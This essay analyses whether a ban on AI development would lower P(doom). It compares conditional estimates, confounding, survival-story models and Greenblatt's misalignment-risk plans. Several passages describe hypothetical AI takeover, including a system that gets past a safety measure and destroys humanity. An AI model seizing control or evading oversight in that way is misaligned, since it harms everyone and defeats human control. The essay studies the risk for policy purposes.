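# Would a ban on AI development lower the probability of doom? Comparing estimates with and without one

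## What P(doom) measures, and why one number cannot settle the case for a ban

P(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction or a comparably permanent loss. The term appeared on internet forums by 2010 and spread after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. It reached the general public in September 2026. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that lawmakers and investors began asking that month why companies were racing to build something their own researchers feared. People now quote these estimates when arguing about whether governments should stop AI development, but a single estimate is a poor guide to that question.

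Suppose two people both put P(doom) at 30%. The first thinks that a ban, meaning an enforced prohibition on developing more capable AI, would cut the risk to 5%, because researchers would have decades to work out how to control such systems. The second expects careful companies to obey the ban and reckless ones to carry on in secret, which would raise the risk to 35%. They disagree about whether the ban would lower the risk, which is what a legislator voting on it most needs to know.

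Their shared 30% is an unconditional estimate, which averages over everything the world might do, including banning AI. They differ in their conditional estimates, P(doom | ban) and P(doom | no ban), where the vertical bar means "given". As far as AI risk goes, the case for a ban depends on how much lower the first is than the second.

A single figure is still informative, because a ban can't remove more risk than there is. Someone who puts the risk without a ban at 0.1% can expect a ban to lower it by at most 0.1 percentage points. When the physicist Max Tegmark and the policy analyst Dean Ball debated AI policy, Tegmark put P(doom) above 90% and Ball put it below 0.1%, which largely explains why they wanted different laws. The number settles much less between people who say 10% and 60%, since either figure could justify drastic measures if they worked, but neither shows that such measures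 would work.

### Which outcome, and by when

People mean different things by "doom". As Scribner (2026) points out in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, some mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society. Their public estimates are therefore probabilities of different outcomes. Scribner lists Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, at 10% to 25% for a "catastrophic outcome", Elon Musk at around 20%, and the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy at 99.99%. The mathematician Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, means only extinction, and remarks that a 30% chance of it within five years is not an extreme position in some circles.

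In 2023 Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI models on human feedback, published separate probabilities for outcomes that people kept treating as one. He used "AI takeover" to mean, roughly, AI systems gaining lasting control against human wishes, whether or not humans die out. He used "powerful AI" to mean AI good enough to make human labor obsolete.

| Outcome | Christiano's estimate, 2023 |
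|---|---|
| AI takeover, in total | 22% |
| Takeover by AI systems that humans build | 15% |
| Takeover later, by smarter systems that AI builds | 7% |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% |
| Most humans die because of an AI takeover | 11% |
| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% |

Anyone could quote 11%, 20%, 22% or 46% as Christiano's P(doom), because all four are on his list of estimates. The 20% is the probability that most humans die, meaning more than half, so it is not an extinction estimate. The 46% is the probability that humanity's future is ruined once people have powerful AI, and AI takeover accounts for less than half of it. Christiano told readers to treat the figures as having half a significant digit, and said that he might answer 33% one day and 66% another. The figures date from 2023, and he has since grown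 more alarmed about the near term.

Whether a ban looks good can depend on which outcome counts as doom. Suppose a ban lowered the chance of AI takeover, but enforcing it took worldwide surveillance that made permanent tyranny more likely. The ban would then do less to improve humanity's chance of keeping a future worth having than to prevent takeover, and could even reduce that chance.

Estimates of P(doom) also depend on the period they cover. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) reports that the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project in which AI systems do the forecasting, puts the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050.

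A fixed deadline can also make a ban look more effective than it is. If a ban held for ten years and then lapsed, and nobody had learned anything in the meantime, extinction by AI "within the next decade" would become very unlikely, but the danger would only have moved to the decade after. Christiano's ten-year figures from 2023 are counted from the arrival of powerful AI, whenever that is, so delay alone doesn't change them. A fair comparison needs the same outcome with and without a ban, and a horizon long enough to include what happens after the ban ends.

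### Whether the number already includes a response

Christiano's 2023 figures were all-things-considered estimates, so they took into account that people would try to prevent the harm. A commenter suggested instead giving separate estimates for p(doom | no effective societal response), which the commenter put at 95% or more, and for the probability that governments, companies and everyone else do respond effectively. With separate estimates, two people can find out whether they disagree about the technology or about human institutions.

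In his reply, Christiano put the chance of a takeover by human-built AI systems at about 50% with no effort to avoid it, and at 15% with the efforts he expected. If the lack of effort continued indefinitely, he would put it at 80% to 90%. He also doubted that "no effort" described a coherent world, since it is hard to separate regulation from the precautions companies take for their own reasons.

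The reader turned out to mean that whatever measures people tried had proved too weak for the actual danger. Setting that condition comes close to assuming the answer. If the response was insufficient, one would expect disaster, so a figure near 100% almost follows from the wording. A ban is a better condition because a government can choose to enact one, though it can't guarantee that the ban will hold.

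Eliezer Yudkowsky, among the most pessimistic writers on AI, dislikes exchanging P(doom) figures partly for this reason. In remarks that *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* reproduces, he says that "you want action-conditional doom" and that people with the same number may have wildly different models of the world. He would rather ask for the minimum policy that would prevent extinction. Commenters objected that he doesn't specify whose policy he means or, since a policy only changes a probability, whether "prevent" means a remaining risk of 10%, 1% or zero. The post itself more modestly suggests separating the risk of building superintelligence (AI much more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks) soon and with present techniques from the risk all things considered.

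Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, calls the concept of P(doom) "badly misleading". He argues that outcomes depend on choices, and says he kept hearing people at AI companies quote a probability of doom as though their own choices had no bearing on it. A bystander can still sensibly estimate the probability by forecasting what governments will do and averaging over the possibilities, just as people ask whether their side will win a war, which also depends on choices. A government deciding whether to ban AI has less use for such an estimate, because it doesn't need a forecast of its own decision.

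Judging a ban requires one estimate with it and one without it, and one reader gave Nielsen both. This reader put the chance that any human would be alive in a hundred years at 7%, or 98% if all AI research "magically" stopped. The 98% therefore assumes a ban that nobody breaks, which real governments cannot impose.

A low estimate can be ambiguous in the same way. An OpenAI employee who called the odds of superintelligence killing or disempowering humanity "tiny" for the next few decades explained that this took humanity's response into account, and that it was not the risk for a world that sleepwalked into disaster. The same employee opposed a ban or pause on AI in general but would happily have supported a well-made preemptive ban on dangerous superintelligence. The low estimate rested partly on other people taking the danger seriously, so it is not evidence that nobody needs to act.

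### The figures of autumn 2026

The public argument grew quickly after a September 8, 2026 post by Jacob Coxon, who had done research at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Coxon wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade" (Fortune, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, backed him and put the chance of human extinction within the next decade above 10%.

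Coxon had given a date without a probability, and Hubinger's date was years later, around 2036. Some news coverage combined the two claims. The Irish Times' headline *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) pairs Hubinger's 10% with Coxon's earlier date. Thairath Online's *Anthropic Researcher Warns Over 10% Chance AI Could Exterminate All Humans* (2026) says the risk applies if development continues "without controls", a condition that doesn't appear in other outlets' quotes from Hubinger. Adding it turns an unconditional estimate into a conditional one and could lead readers to infer that controls would bring the risk below 10%.

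Gaydio reported that Hubinger considered the risk from present models low and was worried about superintelligence arising as AI builds smarter versions of itself. The British politician Darren Jones cited Hubinger in a letter calling for a new multinational treaty on AI. A 10% risk of extinction is an excellent reason to look into a treaty, but it is not evidence that a given treaty would reduce that risk.

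Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies and tests advanced AI, gave a much higher figure in October. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), he puts the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. He claims no precision, and says that what people do over the next two to ten years will determine the outcome, though the deaths could come later. Because his odds account for human actions, the 50% seems to be an unconditional estimate, averaged over scenarios with and without a pause. He also thinks the time to pause is now.

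In lectures in Toronto in November, shortly after joining the board of the OpenAI Foundation, Christiano warned of takeover. He defined it this time as AI systems being in charge on Earth, with any human who wanted to stop them about as powerless as a private citizen facing the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die, but the definition does not require deaths. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he called the risk over the next three years high, and "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He hoped the true figure was lower because he hoped governments would slow development sharply, but even then he considered the risk "exceptionally high".

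A week later, he said in *Paul Christiano*, a podcast interview published by Patel (2026), that the risk of takeover over the next year looked more like 10% than 1%, and significantly more than 10% if developers went full speed ahead without precautions that slowed them down. The two figures, 10% after a year and 50% after three, don't belong on one curve because only the 10% allows for some slowing. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) reworded the condition on the 50% figure, so that it applied if labs "fail to take proactive steps". That is a different condition, because a company could take many proactive steps and still develop AI as fast as it can.

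Of the three men, Christiano came closest to comparing the risk with and without measures to slow AI development. He gave a number for the risk without them but described the risk with them only in words. None of the three headline figures is an estimate of the risk under a ban.

### Bans, pauses and slowdowns

An estimate of the risk under a ban also depends on what the ban prohibits and when it ends. Here, a ban has no fixed end date. A pause lasts for a limited time or until stated conditions are met. Under a controlled slowdown, countries agree to let AI capabilities keep rising, but slowly and under inspection.

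Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano wants a narrow pause, in which companies stop improving their training algorithms until their security can withstand theft. He thinks this would take at least months, and possibly six to 12. Irving, interviewed by Reed (2026) in June, described two larger steps. One is a last-minute pause of at least a few months, when a company is close to training a very dangerous model. Developers would move resources from capabilities to safety, and could use safer algorithms that run two to ten times slower. The other is a treaty under which several countries slow down or stop for longer. Irving thinks governments should attempt both. There is no reason to expect P(doom) to be the same under each of these measures.

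The word "conditional" causes needless confusion because it is used in two senses. A "conditional pause" is a policy under which development stops once a model crosses some threshold in tests, for example by completing 80% of the steps needed to copy itself and survive on its own. Development resumes when the developer can show that the model is safe. A conditional probability is an estimate that takes some policy as given. P(doom | conditional pause) uses both senses, and anyone estimating it has to allow for the chance that the tests miss a dangerous model.

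In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter that brought proposals to halt AI to a wide public. It asked all AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Musk signed the letter, but Yudkowsky refused and wrote in TIME that a six-month pause would be better than nothing but that the letter asked for too little.

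In October 2025 the institute published a shorter and more drastic statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and strong public support for doing it. In the institute's polling, 64% agreed and 5% favored the status quo. Although the statement uses the word "prohibition", it describes a conditional pause that covers only superintelligence, not all more capable AI. The conditions are so demanding that the pause might never end. Advocates then drafted treaties to give the idea legal form.

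By September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had also introduced a bill in the US Congress. AI safety advocates applauded it. TheWrap reported that the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, called it a "profound mistake", arguing that China would keep developing advanced AI even if the United States stopped. That is a claim about P(doom | ban). If it is right, a ban that binds only one country could leave the risk unchanged, or raise it if the developers who take the lead are less careful than those who stopped.

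## The arithmetic of the comparison

A ban that fails could leave the world worse off than no ban at all. An estimate of P(doom | ban) has to cover that possibility as well as success, and weigh each by its probability. Four numbers are enough for a first attempt:

- *h*, the probability that the ban holds until people know how to build more capable AI with adequate safety
- the AI risk if the ban holds
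- the AI risk if the ban fails
- the background risk that the ban adds, meaning any extra chance of extinction or permanent collapse from causes other than AI

They combine like this:

P(doom | ban) = h × (AI risk if it holds) + (1 − h) × (AI risk if it fails) + added background risk

The last term covers catastrophes that AI could have prevented, such as a pandemic that kills everyone. These aren't strictly AI doom, but they belong in the sum because escaping AI would do people little good if they then died of something else it could have prevented. The term includes only the risk that a ban adds, since pandemics and nuclear war threaten the world with or without one.

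Suppose the risk without a ban is 30%. A ban that holds would cut the AI risk to 10%. Some risk would remain because people might lift the ban after wrongly concluding that they had solved the problem. A ban that fails would raise the AI risk to 40%, perhaps because only the careful developers obeyed it. Either way, the ban adds two percentage points of background risk. If the ban has an even chance of holding, the total risk is (0.5 × 10%) + (0.5 × 40%) + 2% = 27%, which is three points lower than without the ban.

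If the ban holds, it lowers the probability of doom by 18 points, from 30% to 12%, but if it fails, it raises the probability by 12 points, to 42%. The expected change is zero when h, the probability that the ban holds, is 12 / (12 + 18), or 0.4. On these numbers, anyone who gives the ban less than a 40% chance of holding should oppose it.

If a failed ban merely returns the AI risk to 30%, failure adds only the two points of background risk. The ban then breaks even when its probability of success is 2 / (2 + 18), or 0.1.

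| h | P(doom \| ban) if failure means 40% | P(doom \| ban) if failure means 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42% | 32% |
| 0.1 | 39% | 30% |
| 0.25 | 34.5% | 27% |
| 0.4 | 30% | 24% |
| 0.5 | 27% | 22% |
| 0.75 | 19.5% | 17% |
| 1 | 12% | 12% |

Someone who puts h at 0.25 should oppose the ban under the first set of assumptions and support it under the second. The effects of a failed ban can therefore matter as much as the likelihood that it fails.

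A failed ban could be better than none. If it gave researchers ten useful years before it collapsed, the AI risk after failure might be 25%. Adding two points of background risk from the ban would bring the total to 27%, so even a ban that was certain to fail would leave the risk lower than the 30% without one. But a ban could also create an overhang, in which computing power and better algorithms accumulate while it lasts and make progress faster once it ends. If the ban added five points of background risk instead of two, the break-even point in the first example would rise from 0.4 to 0.5.

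The variable h is the chance that a ban lasts until the safety work is done, not the chance that it lasts a given number of years. A 20-year ban fails if the work needs 30. Slow research therefore lowers h just as cheating does, but the record of past treaties is evidence only about how long a ban might last.

The formula is crude because it assigns the same 40% and the same two points of background risk to a ban that collapses after one year and a ban that collapses after 30. Anyone who thinks the timing matters can split failure into early and late collapse and give each its own numbers.

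### Observing a ban and imposing one

The formula gives a useful answer only if its inputs describe what a ban would do to the world as it is. An estimate of P(doom | ban) can easily describe a different world, the sort that bans AI.

Imagine that 30% of possible worlds have capable institutions, with governments that regulate competently and keep their agreements. Each of these worlds has a 60% chance of banning AI and a 10% chance of doom. The other 70% have weak institutions, with a 5% chance of banning AI and a 50% chance of doom. Suppose also that the ban does nothing, so that doom is exactly as likely with it as without it in either kind of world. Among 2,000 such worlds, the expected numbers are:

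| | Capable institutions | Weak institutions | All worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worlds with a ban | 360 | 70 | 430 |
| of which doomed | 36 | 35 | 71 |
| Worlds without a ban | 240 | 1,330 | 1,570 |
| of which doomed | 24 | 665 | 689 |

Of the 430 worlds with a ban, 71 are doomed, so P(doom | ban) is about 17%. Of the 1,570 without one, 689 are doomed, so P(doom | no ban) is about 44%. The gap comes entirely from the mix of worlds, not from any effect of the ban: 84% of the worlds that ban AI have capable institutions, compared with 15% of those that don't.

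Statisticians call this confounding. A common cause, here the quality of institutions, influences both the choice and the outcome, so the two are correlated even if the choice has no effect. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (Dynomight, 2025) gives a medical example. People with high vitamin D levels are about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke. Randomized trials, which remove those differences, suggest that taking vitamin D reduces the risk of death slightly at most.

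To find the effect of a choice, one has to imagine intervening. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) defines an intervention as setting a variable by a process that overrides its usual causes and leaves everything else working as before. In its example of a gas grill, a high flame is normally a sign that someone has connected the gas, but not if someone has poured kerosene into the grill and lit it with a match. Similarly, a ban is evidence that governments are capable only if they arrive at it themselves rather than having it imposed from outside.

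The second idea is written P(doom | do(ban)). To calculate it in the example, we weight each kind of world by its share of all worlds, rather than its share of the worlds that ban AI. This gives 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 50% = 38%. P(doom | do(no ban)) is also 38%, so the ban's effect is correctly calculated as zero.

Even a market of well-informed people can produce the same error. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* (Anders_H, 2015) describes Americans betting on whether North Korea would launch a nuclear attack if they elected Hillary Clinton or Jeb Bush. In the example, the winner has no effect on the chance of an attack, which is 2/7, and every bettor knows this. But the correct betting odds imply a 1/3 chance of attack under Clinton and 1/4 under Bush, because whether Kim Jong-un stays in power is linked to both the election result and the attack. A voter who followed the market would choose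 Bush, even though electing him would not lower the risk.

Anders_H was sure of only one solution, in which the government promises in advance to let the market alone choose the president, and the exchange reverses every bet on the candidate who isn't chosen. Dynomight argues that even this wouldn't make people bet what they believe. The other option is to estimate the probabilities separately for each state of the confounder and then take the weighted average, as with the 38% above. Anders_H doubted that this was feasible for a real market, because people may disagree about what the confounders are and each one multiplies the number of cases to estimate. A randomized trial of an AI ban is impossible with only one planet, and the possible confounders include the competence of governments, relations between the United States and China, how frightened the public is, and how hard AI turns out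 to be to control.

Confounding can also make a ban look worse than it is. The economist Robin Hanson, who invented futarchy, a scheme for making decisions with betting markets, warned in 2013 that a decision can reveal information only the decision-maker had. If governments ban AI mainly after discovering something terrifying, a ban is evidence that doom is more likely, even if the ban itself reduces the risk.

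Suppose AI is hard to control in half of all worlds, where the risk of doom is 60% without a ban and 40% with one. In the other half it is easy to control, and the risk is 10% without a ban and 5% with one. Governments ban AI in half of the hard worlds but only 5% of the easy ones. P(doom | ban) is then about 37% and P(doom | no ban) about 27%, so the ban seems to add ten points of risk. But the risk would be 35% with no ban in any world and 22.5% with a ban in all of them.

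The direction of the bias depends on why people expect a ban to happen. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt gave P(doom) estimates for several policies in the comments on *Lying is cowardice, not strategy*. He said the estimates included updates on what else would be true if each policy were adopted, since very strong international coordination on a pause probably means that other good things are happening too. This is a proper way to forecast, but it makes the differences between the estimates a poor measure of what each policy would achieve.

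Hanson doesn't accept that this undermines futarchy. He replied to Dynomight that bets and decisions should use the same kind of conditional probability, but took no position on which kind. A government that already knows how capable it is can largely avoid the dispute about its own competence, because it learns nothing new about its institutions from its vote. In the first example, once one holds the kind of world fixed, the ban makes no difference however one calculates.

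The numbers in the formula also depend on how the ban comes about. A ban might hold 50% of the time if legislatures pass it readily, but only 30% of the time if campaigners push it through reluctant ones. With the first example's other numbers unchanged, P(doom | ban) would be 27% in the first case, which is lower than the risk without a ban, and 33% in the second, which is higher.

The break-even point can also be wrong. Suppose someone puts the AI risk after a failed ban at 40% because bans fail under incompetent governments, which also handle AI badly. Say that half of all worlds have such governments and face a 40% risk whether or not they try a ban. The better-governed half face a 20% risk if they try no ban or their ban fails, and 10% if it holds. The average risk without a ban is still 30%, and a ban that holds in every well-governed world still gives 27%. But a failed ban now adds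 only the two points of background risk that any ban adds, while a ban that holds lowers the AI risk by ten points. The ban therefore breaks even at an h of 0.2. The original calculation gave 0.4 because it counted harm from bad government as an effect of the ban.

### The guess about bans inside an ordinary P(doom)

Most people who publish a P(doom) give one unconditional figure, which already contains a guess about whether humanity will ban AI. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, make that guess visible. The three philosophers ask how humanity could survive, instead of how AI could destroy it, and consider four ways:

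- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans research that would make AI extremely powerful.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI systems exist, but their goals don't lead them to destroy humanity.
- **Oversight:** people can reliably detect and disable the systems that do have such goals.

Destruction here means extinction, a drastic fall in population over thousands of years, or humans losing the ability to make meaningful choices. AI systems holding political power over humans would not be enough by itself. The period considered is a few thousand years.

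Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail, so their P(doom) is the product of the four probabilities of failure. They compare it to tossing up to four weighted coins, where the first head saves everyone. Each probability is conditional on the earlier tosses coming up tails. For example, the probability that alignment fails is calculated given that neither science nor a ban has stopped AI from becoming extremely powerful.

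The paper works through the calculation for five imaginary people. The table shows the chance each person gives to each way of surviving, and the resulting P(doom). The last column, which is not in the paper, gives P(doom) without a ban, calculated by dividing P(doom) by the probability that the ban fails. This assumes that the chances of the other three ways of surviving stay the same.

| Person | Technical plateau | Ban | Alignment | Oversight | P(doom) | P(doom) with no ban |
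|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% | 12.5% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% | 27% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% | 68.4% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% | 72.9% |

Most of the disagreement between the pessimist and the cultural plateau fan is about politics. Their P(doom) figures are about 18 points apart, but their estimates of doom without a ban are less than five points apart. The cultural plateau fan thinks a successful ban is three times as likely as the pessimist does. If both published only their P(doom), the cultural plateau fan's greater confidence in a ban would look like less worry about AI.

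These figures don't fit directly into the formula for P(doom | ban), because Cappelen and colleagues count a ban as a success only if it protects humanity for thousands of years, so a successful ban reduces the risk to zero by definition. The cultural plateau fan's 30% could be a 60% chance that governments enact a ban multiplied by a 50% chance that it lasts, or a 30% chance that they enact one that is certain to last. A legislator who can get a ban enacted cares about the chance that it lasts, which can't be worked out from the 30% alone. Any harm from a failed ban would have to be included as lower odds that alignment and oversight succeed.

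The four ways of surviving can also interfere with one another. Cappelen and colleagues think that accidents are one of the more plausible routes to a ban, though they propose only preparing to use accidents that happen, not causing them. In a case they describe, a safety measure stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Because the city survives, nobody acts, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the same safety measure and destroys humanity. Better oversight may therefore make a ban less likely, so one can't estimate the chance of each separately and then multiply.

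Sterri and Skjelbred (2025), in *Automation and its Discontents*, object that relying on accidents has ethical and practical problems. They would rather draw support for a ban from workers angry at losing their jobs to AI. In their published reply, Cappelen and colleagues doubt this would produce a worldwide ban. They know of no good examples of labor unrest permanently banning automation in a field, and discontented American workers have little influence over Chinese policy.

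A more basic objection, from the philosopher Leonard Dung, is that the product overstates the risk if the list of survival stories is incomplete, which makes it an upper bound on P(doom) rather than an estimate. Dung's example is a world with many superhuman AI systems, some of them hostile to humans, in which none can take over because the others would stop it. This scenario fits poorly under oversight, because humans aren't overseeing the systems. Adding a fifth category for "everything else" doesn't help, since nobody can estimate the probability of scenarios they haven't thought of.

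Dung recommends combining the method with the older one of adding up the ways in which AI could destroy humanity. The older method misses some routes to destruction, so it gives a lower bound. If the lower bound exceeded the upper bound, at least one of the estimates must be wrong.

Cappelen and colleagues accept the point in principle but doubt that they have overstated the risk by much. They compare their method to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing reasons the friend might not, such as illness, a better party or a babysitter who cancels. The list may leave out some reasons, but it covers most of them. The analogy is weaker than it looks, because people have plenty of experience with friends missing parties and none with a civilization living alongside superhuman AI.

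Leaving out Dung's story, in which rival AI systems save humanity, inflates the risk without a ban and makes a ban look more useful than it is, because those systems can help only if someone builds them. If they had a 20% chance of saving humanity after everything else failed, the cultural plateau fan's estimate of the risk without a ban would fall from about 68% to 55%. Svarc's *Defending Alignment* (2025) also challenges the 68% figure, arguing that the original paper fails to show that extremely powerful AI would come into destructive conflict with humans. If this persuaded a cultural plateau fan to raise the odds of alignment from 20% to 60%, their estimate of the risk without a ban would halve to 34%.

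The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh points out that some dangers accumulate, so AI could still pose a risk under a ban. Systems no more powerful than the ban allows could spread through banks, armies and governments, and leave them so fragile and interconnected that a single shock brings them down, much as shrinking cash reserves at banks can lead to a financial crisis. Cappelen and colleagues reply that AI able to cause extinction slowly would count as extremely powerful by their definition, so a technical plateau would rule it out. That reply keeps their definition consistent, but legislators would have to decide which systems a real ban covers, and they could easily permit the ones that worry Vredenburgh, so the AI risk should be more than zero even if a ban holds.

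Publishing an unconditional P(doom) can also make it wrong. Suppose governments would ban AI if experts put P(doom) above 20%, and a ban would cut the risk from 40% to 5%. Any published estimate above 20% would then lower the true figure to 5%, and any other estimate would leave it at 40%, so no single number is correct once it is public. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) proves that such situations exist and gives the example of a forecast of rising Covid-19 cases that leads governments to prevent them. It proposes publishing conditional forecasts instead, as climate scientists do when they predict temperatures for several levels of pollution. The forecast "5% with a ban and 40% without" remains correct whatever governments do, although events can test only one of its two estimates.

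### Whether a 5% risk is enough

Gloor (2024), in *AI pause can be the best course of action*, disagrees with critics who say that pausing AI is so extreme that only a very high probability of ruin could justify it. Gloor puts the risk at 70%, but writes that even if it were only 5%, and a five-year pause would reduce it to 4%, the pause "would clearly be good". Gloor thinks this reduction would be worth the preventable deaths that would occur during those five years. For Gloor, what matters most is whether pausing reduces the risk, and it is frustrating that people spend so much more time arguing about how high the risk is.

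Gloor is right that a high baseline isn't necessary, but it isn't sufficient either. *Pause For Thought* describes a 2023 debate in which every participant thought AI was dangerous and possibly a threat to the world, but they couldn't agree on whether a pause was possible or whether it would make things better or worse.

But the baseline still matters, because a pause has side effects that don't shrink when the baseline is lower. Gloor's example cuts the risk from AI by a fifth. If the pause also added two percentage points of background risk, the total would rise from 5% to 6%. At a baseline of 30%, the same changes would lower the total to 26%. The lower the risk from AI, the more certain one has to be that a pause has no serious side effects.

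The 4% also has to include the chance that the pause fails. Suppose the pause is equally likely to succeed or fail, success would bring the AI risk down to 2%, failure would leave it at 5%, and the added background risk is half a percentage point. The total is then Gloor's 4%. If a failed pause would instead raise the AI risk to 7%, the total is 5%, and the pause does not lower the overall risk.

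Gloor asks for a "robust argument" that pausing lowers the risk, and Gloor's own argument requires one. It doesn't require measuring these probabilities to within one percentage point, which nobody can do. People can know that seat belts save lives without knowing how likely they are to crash. But at a baseline of 5%, the case for pausing has to be strong enough to rule out fairly small harms.

Timing is another condition. One commenter imagined a loud campaign to stop GPT-5 because it might end the world, after which GPT-5 was released and nothing terrible happened. The same then happened with GPT-6 and GPT-7. By the time a dangerous model arrived, people would ridicule the idea of a pause. The commenter, who thought 5% was much too high, would wait to advocate a pause until there was a significant chance of imminent danger. Gloor agreed that timing was important. The objection is to campaigning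 too early and failing, so it doesn't show that a successful early pause would be harmful. Waiting is also risky because people may not recognize the last safe moment to stop.

The pause in Gloor's example also ends after five years. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* argues there is a considerable chance that society would impose an indefinite ban instead, and compares it to the bans on human cloning and on editing genes that children inherit, which may never end. If it held, an indefinite ban would avoid more AI risk than a five-year pause, but people would go without the benefits of advanced AI for much longer, and the added background risk could keep growing. Gloor answers such worries by comparing no pause with the best pause that advocates could realistically get, rather than with one that makes no attempt to limit the side effects.

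Finally, the comparison depends on whose lives count. Cutting the risk of extinction from 5% to 4% would prevent 80 million expected deaths among the roughly eight billion people alive today. If only those people matter, a five-year pause that achieves this cut is worth it only if the delay causes fewer than 80 million deaths, for example by holding up new medicines. Someone who also cares about the generations who would never be born could accept far more deaths from the delay.

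## Researchers' own estimates under different policies

Few researchers have published a probability of doom for more than one policy. Greenblatt (2025) gives the fullest set of estimates in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*. He describes five scenarios with different amounts of political will to prevent AI takeover, and for each he proposes a plan and estimates the risk that would remain. The scenarios also differ in lead time, which is the time developers can spend on safety work before they have to build more capable AI to keep up with rivals.

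### Greenblatt's Plans A to E

Plan A needs strong international cooperation. Countries let AI capabilities rise slowly and under control, and researchers get about ten years for a very large safety effort. Plan B needs only the US government, which secures one to three years of lead time. In Plan C, the leading AI company is two to nine months ahead of its rivals and uses that lead to work on safety. It then quickly hands the work over to AI systems, and the handover may be "janky".

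In Plan D, the company as a whole has little interest in the problem. A small team inside it gets limited computing power and tries to extract useful safety research from the AI systems and prepare for a plausibly safe handover. Plan E is for a world where almost nobody is making an effort, so the priority is to create political will.

Charbel Raphael, an AI safety researcher, sets out the estimates as follows, though he disputes some of them. The last column is the chance of each scenario multiplied by the risk of AI takeover in it.

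| Plan | Who acts | Lead time | Chance of scenario | Takeover risk | Contribution to total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Major powers, by agreement | 10 years | 5% | 7% | 0.35% |
| B | US government | 1–3 years | 10% | 13% | 1.30% |
| C | Leading AI company | 2–9 months | 25% | 20% | 5.00% |
| D | Small team in a company | – | 45% | 45% | 20.25% |
| E | Almost nobody | – | 15% | 75% | 11.25% |
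| Total | | | 100% | | 38.15% |

The total is the unconditional estimate of AI takeover that these figures imply. Its decimals come from the multiplication and don't indicate real precision.

The total already includes a 5% chance of Plan A. If we rule Plan A out, the other four scenarios share the remaining 95%, and the risk is 37.8% / 0.95, or about 40%. Greenblatt's estimates therefore give a risk of 7% with an international slowdown and about 40% without one. His overall estimate of 38% is close to the second figure because he doubts the slowdown will happen.

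No campaigner or government can choose Plan A for the whole world, but they might make it more likely. Suppose they moved ten percentage points of probability from Plan D to Plan A, so that Plan A had a 15% chance and Plan D a 35% chance. The total risk would fall by 0.1 × (45% − 7%), or 3.8 points, to about 34%.

Moving the same ten points from Plan D to Plan C would lower the total by 2.5 points. That is about two-thirds of the benefit of moving them to Plan A, and it requires one company to behave well for a few months instead of several governments to cooperate for ten years. In Greenblatt's estimates, going from D to C removes 25 points of risk, while going from C to A removes 13. He also thinks the world will most likely end up in C or D, with a combined chance of 70%. He concludes that people should mostly work on those two plans, and stresses the role of AI companies' staff and leaders,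 although he estimates that an international slowdown would be by far the safest outcome.

The 33-point gap between 7% and 40% probably overstates what a treaty would achieve. Greenblatt sorts scenarios by political will, so governments in the Plan A scenarios also take the danger seriously and fund safety research. Some of that would lower the risk even without the extra years, which is the confounding problem again. He had said that his 2023 estimates included updates of this kind.

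Confounding also affects the 3.8-point estimate. A campaign would bring about a deal in worlds that were already close to one, and those worlds are unlikely to be typical of either Plan D or Plan A. Their risk without a deal might be below 45%, because many people there are already worried. Their risk with a deal might be above 7%, because the deal only just went through. If those risks were 35% and 15%, the same ten-point shift would lower the total risk by two points.

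Greenblatt defines Plan A as a world that gets the ten years, so the 7% estimate doesn't cover a treaty that countries sign and then abandon. If a treaty has an even chance of delivering the ten years, and failure returns the world to the 40% average, signing gives a risk of 23.5%. If failure instead leaves the world in Plan E, with a 75% risk, signing gives 41%, which is slightly worse than not signing.

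Charbel Raphael mainly disputes the 13% estimate for Plan B. The United States can spend one to three years on safety only if China doesn't use those years to catch up, and Charbel Raphael doubts that Plan B explains how to prevent China from doing so. In a brief reply, Greenblatt mentioned sabotaging Chinese AI companies.

Charbel Raphael then asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to reason like a superforecaster and give a probability "more accurate than 13%". It answered about 27%, with a range of 15% to 45%. This is weak evidence, because the wording of the request more or less ruled out 13% as an answer. The objection about China is a good one regardless of Claude's estimate.

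Replacing 13% with 27% raises the total by only 1.4 points, since Plan B has a 10% chance of happening. The change matters more for choosing between plans, because it raises the extra risk of a national effort with a secure lead, compared with an international agreement, from the six points in Greenblatt's figures to 20. Anyone who doubts that the United States can hold off China for years therefore has more reason to want China in the agreement.

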